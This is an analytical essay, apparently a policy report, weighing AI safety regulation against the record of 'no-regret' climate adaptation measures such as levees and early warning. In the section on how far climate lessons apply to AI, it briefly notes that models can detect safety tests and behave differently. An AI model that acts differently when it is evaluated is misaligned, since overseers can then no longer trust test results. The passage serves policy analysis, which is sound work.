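The usual answer is to exempt small companies. Winter and Bullock note that many recent proposals cover only the most capable models for this reason. They also describe a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. By their account, it would have required about five companies to send the Commerce Department one email every few months. Assembling the evaluation results and security details would cost more than sending the email, but five companies of that size could easily afford it. Winter and Bullock's claim that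 the burden is negligible is plausible, but they give no figures for what companies spend on compliance.

Exemptions for startups become harder to design as capable models get cheaper to train. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. A cost limit low enough to cover that model would also cover startups. Regulators can change the limit faster than legislators can, but they still have to choose between burdening startups and exempting some capable models.

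### Rules that rest on disputed beliefs

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say the complaint that California was exceeding its authority rests on a principle of liberal democracy, which is that a government may not restrict its citizens on the strength of a disputed belief if they can reasonably disagree with it. Requiring licences for AI models violates this principle, but public spending on defences does not, because it restricts nobody.

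A determined critic could use the principle to object to transparency duties too. The Californian and New York laws still compel developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risks, and people dispute whether those risks deserve a law. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the reasons for transparency do not depend on the disputed belief. That answer is convincing for a duty to report accidents, which anyone who wants safe products can support, but less so for a duty to explain how a company would stop its model from helping to overthrow a government.

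The principle also protects only one side. It shields people from rules based on beliefs they reject, but does not address people who reasonably think AI is dangerous and never agreed to be exposed to it. If their objections count as well, doing nothing needs a justification just as regulation does. The principle then favours light rules over heavy ones but does not favour having no rules.

### The complaint that the agreed measures are too weak

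Some people who work on AI think the debate about compliance costs misses the point. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, thinks the "most likely outcome" of the present course is an existential catastrophe (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A published safety policy will do little to reassure someone who believes this, and they may worry that it will reassure other people too much.

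These critics can also point to how comfortable the industry is with the measures. Winter and Bullock report that state transparency laws require documents much like those companies already published voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the abandoned federal reporting rule but did not object to the basic idea, and some leading companies have asked for compulsory audits. Winter and Bullock take this as a sign that the measures cost little, but it could equally mean that they achieve little. One clear benefit of requiring what companies already do is that a company under pressure from rivals can no longer quietly stop.

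Some critics would reverse the burden of proof and forbid development until a company shows that its system is safe. One argument for this is that human extinction would be an infinite loss. Winter and Bullock reply that research would continue in authoritarian states, and that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. With infinite stakes on both sides, comparing the expected losses can't settle the question. They rely instead on the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, which won't persuade anyone who thinks a technology that can outthink its makers is fundamentally different from earlier ones.

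Their last reply is that people who want a treaty should support the smaller measures in the meantime. This is good advice only if the smaller measures neither increase the danger nor make the treaty less likely.

### "A Climb to Armageddon"

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety measures may increase the danger from AI. They present the argument as a puzzle in which reasoning that looks sound leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe.

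They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will improve her grip and let her climb higher, but it won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a probable death. The argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A safety failure will happen. (The philosophers suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
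2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures, but the argument doesn't apply to every precaution. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

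The first premise is a stronger claim than it looks. A steady 1% risk each year adds up to a 63% chance of failure over a century. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of failure never reaches 2%, however long we wait. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so fast. They argue that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, that near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than damage, which needs no precision, and that even if safety and danger grew together, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance. These worries are reasonable, though they may, as the philosophers acknowledge, rest on empirical assumptions that need investigation.

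The argument can hold without certainty, though. Suppose that without safety measures, AI fails early and does 10 units of harm, while with them it either never fails or fails later and does 30 units. The measures then reduce expected harm only if they prevent failure more than two-thirds of the time. These figures are invented, but they show that the dispute is about how often a safety measure prevents failure instead of postponing it, and how fast the potential harm grows in the meantime.

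The second premise leaves out what other people do before the climber falls. If safety measures delay failure by ten years, and hospitals and software companies use the time to build defences, a later failure by a stronger system could do less damage. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that defences would keep up, since it is easier to cause harm than to counteract it. They also argue that defences may make the timing of failure more variable, which increases average harm when harm rises steeply with time. If harm equals the square of the number of years before failure, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of harm, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. But they concede that fixing handles to the rock face could be a great idea, because handles both prevent falls and slow them. One example of a handle would be a government team that could spot a failing AI system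 and have it switched off.

The third premise goes wrong if we judge a policy only by the first disaster. Cappelen and colleagues offer a counterexample to their own argument. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it raises the toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000 but lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000, so we should save it. They reply that the future of AI is less fixed than the terrorist's plan. A small disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a large one, and AI that seems safe might attract more funding and become dangerous sooner. They agree that the overall effect is complicated.

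The point about funding is the most relevant to the measures in this debate. A duty to report training compute doesn't make a model safer to run, so it could help developers build more powerful models only by reassuring investors, customers or officials. A safety evaluation could have a more direct effect, because a good result can be the reason a company releases a model. Cappelen and colleagues suggest this mechanism but don't estimate how large the effect might be.

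Few people would deny the fourth premise, but applying it means adding up all the outcomes we expect, including cures for diseases that safer AI might help to find. Cappelen and colleagues consider it dangerous to gamble on those benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can estimate the probabilities, a reply that Cappelen and colleagues list as worth exploring. Even someone who accepts all four premises needn't conclude that we should abandon safety work and let AI development continue. It would be better to stop development, just as it is better to get a climber down from a doomed climb, and Cappelen and colleagues do mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences.

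### Whether small steps displace large ones

Climate researchers have studied a similar fear, that easy measures reduce support for effective ones, which they call crowding out. Six experiments published in 2019 compared a carbon tax of $40 a ton with a "nudge" that enrolled households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out.

In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined they were policymakers. Some could adopt the tax or do nothing. The rest could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70% in the first group and 55% in the second. Later experiments described the tax as more painful, changed the order of the questions, or replaced the climate policies with a retirement savings nudge and higher social security contributions.

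| Comparison | People | Support for tax without nudge, or with tax first | Support for tax with nudge available, or with nudge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax, repeated | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax described as painful | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Painful carbon tax, green energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Painful carbon tax, unrelated retirement nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
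| Carbon tax, order varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Social security, order varied | 401 | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, public policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Social security, public policy graduates | 320 | 64% | 54% |
| Carbon tax, final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Support fell in every case except the one where the nudge addressed a different problem. Four of the nine falls missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the climate results together show a clear, modest effect. Considering the tax first did not make people less keen on the nudge. Expertise did not prevent the effect, as many of the graduates had worked on public policy.

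The effect also disappeared in the final experiment. Support for the tax rose from 60% to 72% when the researchers told people that the nudge would cut emissions only slightly, and to 73% when they instead said that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. Support for the nudge held up in both cases. Many participants had apparently treated the nudge as a cheap solution to the whole problem until the researchers corrected them.

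Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that crowding out is often small and usually avoidable. Small steps can even increase support for large ones if people see both as part of the same effort. Appeals to the environment have sometimes had this effect, while appeals to saving money have sometimes reduced support for policy. Raimi also reports that people are more willing to take a second action if it closely resembles the first. This is consistent with the 2019 experiments, where only the related nudge reduced support for the tax, because the painless nudge had little in common with the costly tax beyond its goal.

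The choice between a transparency law and a ban is uncomfortably similar to the choice between a nudge and a carbon tax. Advocates of optionality stress how little their measures would cost, which can let people hope to avoid stricter ones. The experiments suggest that anyone who promotes a transparency law should say plainly what it will not do. They can't show how large the effect would be in AI policy, because the participants made imaginary choices in a few minutes, while legislators face lobbyists, donors and voters over years. A transparency law also produces information, unlike a default electricity plan, and bad news about AI could strengthen the case for a tougher law.

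### What followed the transparency laws

Small steps in AI policy did not prevent larger demands in 2026. California and New York had already passed transparency laws by the spring. In July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that the automation of AI research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not yet ask for a slowdown.

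By September the industry's leaders had gone further. Amodei called for a global slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him (*OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes*, The Irish Times, 2026). The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 23 September Amodei and Altman asked the United Nations Security Council for international safeguards. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause development (*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Borenstein and Peltz, 2026).

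On the same day Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that went far beyond anything in the Asterisk statement. According to the sponsors' summary, by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would do the following:

- ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity;
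- pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has rules and a system for reviewing models;
- make the United States seek international agreements against superintelligence;
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Casar told reporters that relying on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

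The bill carries obvious regret if the risk is small. Its first definition could plausibly cover models already on sale, and an open-ended pause would delay the medical breakthroughs Casar himself hopes for. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked it as a plan for comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computing. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that takes superintelligence seriously, praised the sponsors but withheld its endorsement and asked for "a more measured approach".

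This sequence rules out the crudest form of the displacement argument, because people still demanded more after the transparency laws passed. It doesn't show whether the laws weakened those demands, strengthened them or made no difference, because nobody can observe the same year without the laws. Calls for a slowdown might have come earlier or attracted more support. Other developments also explain those calls better than the laws do. AI improved quickly, and the employees' statement cites the approach of automated AI research as its reason. A caption in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) places the letter after an extensive security incident at OpenAI.

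The people who spoke up are also a poor test of the theory. The carbon tax experiments measured whether people with no special stake in an issue lose interest in a stronger policy, whereas AI researchers and chief executives were never likely to mistake a transparency law for a solution. Displacement would show up among undecided legislators and voters. Cappelletti reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Satisfaction with the existing laws could explain that, but party politics and President Trump's opposition to controls explain it at least as well. A survey that told randomly chosen voters about the transparency laws before asking everyone about a pause would test the theory better than the events of 2026 do.

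### The questions that divide the sides

Most of these arguments turn on facts about particular measures, so neither side can win by arguing about AI policy in general. Five questions matter most:

- What does the measure cost in full, once we count staff time, the effect on small companies and the danger that an agency will misuse its powers?
- How long will it stay useful, given how quickly a threshold like the one in SB 1047 can go out of date?
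- Does it give officials, investors or the public false comfort, and do they then take risks they would otherwise have avoided?
- Does anyone use the information it produces to change a decision?
- Does it bring a benefit large enough to cover its cost if the risk from AI turns out to be small?

Thierer's side doubts the answers to the first and last questions, while supporters of a ban worry most about false comfort and unused information. Both sides have reason to care how quickly a measure goes out of date, because an obsolete rule can keep costing money and reassuring people long after it stops being useful.

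## How often no-regret climate measures worked or failed

Climate planners have recommended no-regret measures since at least 2001, but nobody can yet say what percentage of them have worked. Researchers have found many adaptation projects that disappointed or did harm and some that clearly worked, but very few have measured what a project achieved.

### How few studies measure the result

Berrang-Ford, Siders and colleagues (2021), in *A systematic global stocktake of evidence on human adaptation to climate change*, used machine learning to sort 48,816 articles published between 2013 and 2019. They kept the 1,682 that described adaptation people had carried out, and a network of 126 researchers extracted the evidence. Among other things, they looked at whether the adaptation had reduced anyone's risk.

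About 62% of the articles stated or implied that adaptation had reduced risk. Only 58 articles, or 3.4%, seemed to contain a formal assessment, and the team read those more closely. Thirty of them, fewer than one in fifty of all the articles, had first-hand evidence that risk had fallen, such as higher crop yields or people eating more. Nine had measured people's capacity to adapt but not their risk. The other 19 relied on secondary evidence or on a theory of how the project should work.

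Roughly a third of the articles mentioned that adaptation could backfire. An article could mention possible harm without finding any, and it could count towards both this figure and the 62%, so the two figures are not failure and success rates.

Evidence is scarce partly because the benefits of a project may take years to appear, other changes may explain them, and a flood that does no damage leaves nothing to measure. Berrang-Ford and colleagues point out that missing evidence doesn't mean the projects failed, and that reports outside the academic journals may contain more. But they also found that many articles barely considered how a project was supposed to reduce risk, which researchers can do without waiting for results.

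About a third of countries have taken steps towards a national system for monitoring adaptation, and fewer than half of those report on what they have carried out, according to *Decision-Making Options for Managing Risk*, a chapter by New, Reckien and colleagues in the IPCC's 2022 assessment.

### Whether preparing for today's weather is enough

The usual argument for no-regret adaptation is that people who can cope with today's droughts and floods will cope better with future ones. *The dynamics of vulnerability* (Dilling, Daly and colleagues, 2015) checked this against earlier research on natural hazards and climate adaptation. It surveyed over 150 works, according to Nature Climate Change's *Adaptation Policy* (2015), and used much the same definition of no-regrets as UKCIP. Many policies reduced the harm from current weather, but some also made people more vulnerable in other ways. For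 example, Ghanaian workers took up charcoal-making for extra income and degraded the local forest.

Dilling, Daly and colleagues' slides *The Dynamics of Vulnerability and Implications for Climate Change Adaptation*, which predate their article, list six reasons why preparing for today's weather may not prepare people for a changed climate. The illustrations here are mostly invented.

1. People who can withstand a moderate hazard may be helpless against a larger one. A wall that stops a two-metre flood does little against a three-metre one.
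2. Coping with ordinary variation differs from adjusting to a lasting change. A farmer's savings may cover one dry year but not ten in a row.
3. Society keeps changing. If a town doubles in size, its drains may become too small even though rainfall stays the same.
4. Experience of ordinary bad weather doesn't necessarily persuade people to prepare for something worse.
5. A short-term fix can use up flexibility. Households that have already stopped wasting water have less left to save in the next drought.
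6. A measure can shift the danger to other people or to another part of the system.

These are reasons why no-regret measures might disappoint, but the review doesn't estimate how often they do. Some of them also weaken the no-regret claim more than others. A wall that is too low for the future climate may still have repaid its cost in the present one. But if a measure reduces flexibility or harms neighbours enough to outweigh its benefits, it was never no-regret.

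The same researchers interviewed managers of city water systems in the United States about drought. In 15 of 19 cities, managers cited lower water use as a sign that their measures had worked, and in 10 they said the measures limited their flexibility. The managers were mostly satisfied with water conservation, so calling it a failure would be odd. Dilling and colleagues suggested that planners, at least in richer countries, should talk about trade-offs instead of "no regrets". That seems right for a measure with both effects, although its benefits can still far outweigh its drawbacks.

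### Projects that left people worse off

Some adaptation projects have harmed the people they were supposed to help. Norway's development minister asked for a review of how adaptation programmes affect vulnerability, for better or worse. The result was Eriksen, Schipper and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptation interventions and their effect on vulnerability in developing countries*, who examined 34 empirical studies of projects with international funding. They found three kinds of bad outcome:

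- Some projects reinforced existing vulnerability, because local elites captured the benefits or because taking part required land that the poorest people didn't have.
- Some moved vulnerability elsewhere, as when an embankment protected one community at the expense of another downstream.
- Some created new dangers, for example by encouraging people to stay on a dangerous coast.

Eriksen and colleagues trace these outcomes to four causes. Planners knew too little about why particular people were vulnerable. The people affected had too little say in designing and running the projects. Agencies fitted adaptation into development work they already wanted to do. They also rarely asked what would count as success, or who should decide.

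The review is more useful for explaining failures than for counting them. The reviewers started with projects they already knew, then searched by keyword and followed up references. The review also covers every kind of adaptation project, including the forced settlement of herders in Ethiopia, which few planners would call no-regret. Still, the four causes of failure could apply as easily to a modest farming or water project as to a grand one.

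Shah, Haverkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond unintentionality*, argue that researchers are too quick to treat such harm as accidental. They say it recurs because projects operate within unequal political and economic systems, shaped by colonialism and racism, and that better planning alone can't prevent it. They rely on theory and case studies, so they can't show how common the harm is. But once a type of project has repeatedly hurt poor people, planners can foresee the likely harm and should count it from the start when judging whether a similar project is no-regret.

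The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* reported in 2022, with high confidence, that evidence of maladaptation had increased across many sectors and regions since its previous assessment. The increase may partly reflect more research. The summary also recommends, with very high confidence, planning that encourages low-regret actions to minimise maladaptation. It defines a low-regret option as one with net benefits in the current climate and a range of future ones. An option that fits this definition should do more good than harm overall, so the difficulty is telling in advance which options fit.

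In Carbon Brief's *Gauging the success of climate change adaptation* (2023), researchers describe a more recent attempt to sort good options from bad. They scored each option on six criteria: its potential for systemic change and its effects on ecosystems, greenhouse gas emissions, poor people, women and girls, and marginalised ethnic groups. Every option had some potential for both success and maladaptation. Social safety nets and nature restoration did well, while sea defences and water storage carried more risk. The researchers did not score cost, so an option could do well without being worth the money.

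### Early warning and other successes

Early warning systems have one of the strongest claims to be no-regret. Cyclones, floods and heatwaves already kill people, so a forecast that gives people time to reach safety is useful whether or not the climate changes. New and colleagues have high confidence that disaster early warning, among other options, could be extended to most of the world's population.

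Bangladesh is the best-known example. In November 1970, when the country was still East Pakistan, a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people. The government and the Red Crescent then built many storm shelters and set up a network of volunteers to spread warnings. In 2007, Cyclone Sidr, a storm of similar strength, killed about 3,400 people by the official count, roughly 99% fewer. Shelters, greater wealth, and better roads and telephones contributed to the fall as well as warnings, and the damage from a cyclone also depends on where it lands and the state of the tide. But the fall is so large that it would be hard to explain without the warnings and evacuations.

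Warning systems can miss the people who need them most, since New and colleagues cite studies in which climate information often did not reach the most vulnerable and isolated communities. Warnings also help only if people respond to them, so the cost of a warning system should include shelters, transport and drills.

The World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organisation, has the most encouraging figures on adaptation as a whole. Its 2025 study *Strengthening the Investment Case for Climate Adaptation* covers 320 investments in 12 countries and finds that each dollar can yield more than $10.50 in benefits, with average returns between 20% and 27%. Sustainability Online's *Climate adaptation investments ‘yield $10 for every $1 spent’, says WRI* reports "exceptionally high returns" for disaster risk management, which includes early warning.

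WRI counts avoided losses, economic gains such as jobs and bigger harvests, and wider social and environmental benefits. Over half of the benefits arise even if no disaster happens, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Climate adaptation investments yield impressive returns*. If that share applied to the average dollar invested, it would return more than $5 without any disaster, so the average investment would easily pay for itself. This is a tougher test than the no-regret definition requires, because ordinary floods and droughts would continue in a stable climate.

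The average may overstate the projects' returns, though. PreventionWeb's *Strengthening the investment case for climate adaptation* describes the sample as investments that development banks and other climate funders approved between 2014 and 2024. The figures come mainly from the appraisals funders use to decide whether to approve a project, not from measurements made years later. Proposals with poor forecasts are less likely to be approved, so the sample tends to exclude them. WRI thinks the true returns are higher than the appraisals suggest, since only 8% of the appraisals put a full monetary value on all three kinds of benefit. WRI may be right, but appraisals can also leave out costs, such as the harm to people downstream that Eriksen and colleagues describe. Many individual projects could also lose money even if the average return is $10.50.

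### Measures that work and are still too small

A measure can pay for itself many times over and still leave most of the danger in place. Suppose a town expects $100 million of flood damage, and clearing its drains would cost $1 million and prevent $5 million of that damage. The town should clear the drains, but it should still expect $95 million of damage.

Preston, Mustelin and Maloney (2013), in *Climate adaptation heuristics and the science/policy divide*, make this complaint about no-regret adaptation in general. They think such measures are inherently conservative and soon reach their limits, so planners must promptly follow them with something more ambitious. They also worry about "single-action bias", in which people lose interest in doing more once they have done one thing. To counter it, they recommend naming the next steps at the same time as the first. The bias resembles the drop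 in support for a carbon tax in the nudge experiments.

Preston and colleagues also searched writing on climate adaptation from 2003 to 2012 for phrases such as "no regrets", "low regrets" and "win-win", to see how critically other writers used the idea. Of the 108 documents they found, 71 endorsed the approach, 3 were critical and the rest were neutral or irrelevant. The search did not assess how well no-regret measures worked, but the scarcity of criticism suggests that many planners repeated the advice without examining it. Preston and colleagues also found that writers were often vague about whose regret they meant.

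Preston, Dow and Berkhout (2013), in *The Climate Adaptation Frontier*, add a political explanation, which is that no-regret policies are convenient because they avoid trade-offs. Planners can spend years asking whether a measure is justified without asking what it would take to keep people safe, while the problem grows. They project that the number of American homes in coastal flood zones will rise by 40–50% by 2050 and by 100–150% by 2100, so a measure that suits today's coast would protect a shrinking share of the homes at risk.

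The objection applies to a government that treats clearing drains as its whole flood plan, just as the government in the earlier worked example adopted only preparedness. Clearing the drains is not itself a mistake.

### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires a list of measures that planners called no-regret in advance, an agreed test of failure, and evidence of what would have happened without the measures. Each of the main reviews lacks at least one of these, and most lack all three.

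| Review | What it examined | Only no-regret measures? | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilling and colleagues | Over 150 works on hazards and adaptation | Mainly | Examples and theory |
| Preston and colleagues | 108 documents | Yes, with low-regret and win-win | None; it counted opinions |
| Eriksen and colleagues | 34 studies of funded projects | No | Case studies |
| Berrang-Ford and colleagues | 1,682 articles | No | First-hand in 30 articles |
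| WRI | 320 investments | No | Mainly forecasts |

The two reviews that focus on no-regret measures did not measure results, and the reviews with evidence of results cover all kinds of adaptation. A failed irrigation scheme in Eriksen's sample is therefore evidence against no-regret measures only if someone had described the scheme as no-regret, or if it failed for a reason that would also affect no-regret measures.

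Researchers also choose cases because they are interesting. If 100 of 1,000 projects fail, and researchers write up half of the failures and one in twenty of the successes, they will publish 50 failures and 45 successes. A reader would conclude that most projects fail, when 90% worked. Funders that publicise their best projects create the opposite error. Berrang-Ford and colleagues say there is no reliable estimate of how much adaptation reaches the academic literature, so nobody can correct for either bias.

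Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Higuera Roa, Walz and Nehren (2025), in *How to avoid the risk of maladaptation?*, reviewed 86 documents and found no universally accepted definition of maladaptation. Whether a project counts as maladaptation can depend on when it is evaluated, which future climate serves as the comparison, and whose losses are included. A sea wall judged a success after ten years might be judged a failure after fifty. An irrigation project that doubled a district's harvest but pushed its poorest farmers off their land could look like a success in WRI's figures and a failure in Eriksen's. Dilling, in the handbook chapter *Adaptation*, likewise finds no single measure of success and very few studies that support general conclusions.

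Comparison groups are scarce because governments don't place sea walls at random. They build them where the danger is greatest or the residents have the most influence, and both affect later outcomes. Comparing a place with its own past, as in Bangladesh, mixes the effect of the measure with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime.

Another problem is that no-regret measures can't fail under the strict definition, because a measure that turns out to cost more than it yields in a stable climate was never no-regret. It would be more useful to know how often planners wrongly call measures no-regret. Someone could find out by collecting adaptation plans from around 2010, picking out every measure the planners called no-regret, and checking what each has cost and achieved since, but none of these reviews did so.

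### How far the climate record applies to AI

Climate research can't supply a probability that an AI reporting law will fail, but it can suggest problems to look out for. How well those suggestions apply depends on the policy. Climate researchers treat risk as a product of hazard, such as a storm; exposure, meaning the people and property in its path; and vulnerability, meaning how easily they come to harm. Adaptation works almost entirely by reducing exposure and vulnerability. A flood wall, for example, protects a town without changing how much it rains.

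AI policy can change the hazard itself. A licensing rule could stop a company from building a dangerous model, and a safety evaluation could lead it not to release one. The closest climate equivalent is cutting emissions, so the adaptation record offers little evidence of how well such policies would work. It is more relevant to the resilience policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as stronger computer security in hospitals, which leave AI models as they are and make the rest of society less vulnerable.

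Measuring rainfall doesn't change it, but companies respond to measurement and may arrange their training runs to stay under a compute threshold. Safety tests have a similar problem when models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently. The climate record may therefore make monitoring look more dependable than it would be for AI. Lessons about how people respond, such as the levee effect, should transfer better, because a safety measure can falsely reassure officials as easily as a levee can homeowners.

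The number of actors also differs greatly. In the global stocktake, 82% of the articles described adaptation by individuals or households, whereas the abandoned American reporting rule would have covered about five companies. A regulator can watch five companies closely and check whether each one complied, without relying on a sample. But one company's failure could matter more than the good behaviour of the other four, so an average return like WRI's would not be very reassuring. Five companies with large legal departments can also influence a rule in ways that thousands of farmers can't.

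Early warning also has an advantage over many AI policies because it addresses a kind of disaster that has happened before. Bangladesh had suffered terrible cyclones before it built its warning system, and everyone knew that more would come. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, nobody has a comparable record for an AI catastrophe. Advocates of AI policies aimed at harms that already occur, such as cyberattacks, can make the same kind of no-regret claim as advocates of cyclone warnings. For policies aimed only at a future loss of control, they can claim low regret at most.

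AI also changes within months, whereas sea levels change over decades, so Dilling's point that society changes around a measure applies much more strongly to AI policy. But the speed also makes policies easier to evaluate. A legislature could find out within a year or two whether companies' reports had changed any of officials' decisions, provided it recorded how officials made those decisions before the first report arrived and said in advance what would count as failure.

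## How no-regret measures went wrong: floods, water, home insulation and unequal benefit

Researchers have worked out how several no-regret measures went wrong. Levees drew people onto flood plains, efficient irrigation used up more water, and home insulation saved less than a third of the energy engineers had forecast. Adaptation money went disproportionately to places that were easy to reach rather than those that needed it most. Home insulation cuts emissions and is not a form of adaptation, but this section includes it because economists tested its no-regret claim in a randomised experiment, which hardly anyone has done for adaptation.

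### Levees and the people who move in behind them

A levee is a bank or wall that keeps a river or the sea off low land. It stops floods that happen in today's climate, so its supporters can easily present it as no-regret. The American geographer Gilbert White questioned this in *Human Adjustment to Floods*, a dissertation published in 1945. *Gilbert F. White, PhD*, a profile by the Association of State Floodplain Managers, quotes his best-known line: "Floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man." According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, White showed that flood works sometimes fail and can even increase the damage, because people who trust them build on the land behind them.

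Besides this growth, the levee effect can include a false sense of security, which leads residents to cancel their insurance or ignore a warning. Either the growth or the false sense of security can occur without the other.

Neither is enough to make a levee a bad investment. Suppose, with invented figures, that floods reach a town one year in ten and do $10 million of damage each time, for an expected damage of $1 million a year. A levee that lets water through only one year in a hundred cuts this to $100,000. Property behind the levee would have to grow tenfold before the expected damage returned to $1 million. But a single flood would then do $100 million of damage, to people who may never have seen one before. A government might therefore build this levee if it cares about average losses, but not if it fears a single ruinous flood.

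#### Deaths and settlement along the Jamuna

In 1964 engineers built levees at the village of Char Jabbar, in what is now Bangladesh, and many people moved in. The cyclone of November 1970 sent water over the top and killed about 6,000 of them. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) describes this case, then makes a more careful comparison along the Jamuna River. The west bank has had an embankment since the 1960s, while the east bank has none. On the west bank, the town of Sirajganj has stronger defences than Gaibandha.

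The Jamuna reached a record height in 2017. The last column below multiplies each death rate by the population.

| Area | Protection | Population | Deaths per 100,000 in 2017 | Deaths this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural Gaibandha | Embankment | 111,000 | 3 | about 3 |
| Rural Jamalpur | None | 146,000 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Sirajganj town | Stronger embankment | 160,000 | 2 | about 3 |
| Gaibandha town | Weaker embankments | 68,000 | 1 | about 1 |

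The better-protected area had the higher death rate in both pairs, although water covered a similar share of the protected and unprotected land. But the comparison is based on eight or nine deaths in total. One more death in Gaibandha town would have given it a higher rate than Sirajganj. Ferdous and colleagues call the differences limited and advise caution, partly because literacy also varied between the areas.

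The evidence on settlement is stronger. In one protected district on the west bank, population density rose by 22 people per square kilometre a year over about three decades, against 10 in an unprotected district across the river. The gap is narrower as a percentage of the density each district had reached, about 1.3% a year against 0.9%. Sirajganj and Gaibandha grew at similar rates before the embankment, and Sirajganj grew much faster afterwards. Migration for other reasons could explain some of this.

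The embankment also did a lot of good. Protected areas suffer less damage in ordinary years and have had more economic growth. In the protected rural area, 42% of people had electricity, compared with 21% in the unprotected one. So the study doesn't show that the embankment was a mistake.

#### What American levees did to building and insurance

The United States has thousands of levees to compare. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, found that new levees raised the rate of housebuilding by more than 50% compared with unprotected areas, though the effect weakened over the following decades. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, used about 70 years of land-use records and found that after a levee was built, towns generally spread faster onto the protected flood plain than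 across the rest of the county, though in some counties growth slowed.

An increase of 50% is far smaller than the tenfold growth in the invented example. If a town's housing would have grown by 1% a year and instead grew by 1.5%, the town would have about 28% more houses after 50 years. At that rate, the levee effect would cancel only a small part of the benefit. It could matter much more on land that was nearly empty before the levee made it attractive.

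People also bought less insurance. In *Levees*, Vinnakota and Ziff (2023) studied 165 levees and found that flood insurance coverage fell by 20% after construction. In the United States, insurance becomes cheaper, and some owners are no longer required to buy it, only once the government has accredited the levee. Accreditation did not change coverage any further, so households were apparently reacting to the levee itself. Some may have been right to insure less, because the risk had fallen. Those who misjudged the risk could face large uninsured losses, since water that overtops a levee can do as much damage as if there were no levee, or more.

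A levee can have a net benefit and still put some nearby homes at greater risk. In one Mississippi levee district, levees prevented $51 million of flood damage a year but increased the risk for a third of the homes behind them, according to UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*.

#### Evidence against the levee effect

Fusinato, Kobiyama and de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies of the levee effect and similar problems. About 70% reported conclusive evidence of an effect, and only three, about 5%, reported that it was absent or that something had reduced it. These percentages probably overstate how common the effect is because of how researchers choose their cases. Twenty-four of the studies measured only growth in population and property, which Fusinato and colleagues argue can't confirm the effect on its own. This undermines some of the evidence they count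 as conclusive.

The evidence is mixed on whether flood protection gives people a false sense of security and makes them prepare less. *Insurance, public assistance, and household flood risk reduction*, a comparison of Austria, England and Romania, links large flood works to lower preparedness, but a survey can't show that one caused the other. In Launceston, Tasmania, residents and businesses behind the levees knew little about their flood risk and were too optimistic about their protection, but *Living behind the Launceston levee* (2022) offers only weak evidence that this made them prepare less. In Brisbane, people living below a dam remembered past floods, did not feel safe and kept taking precautions.

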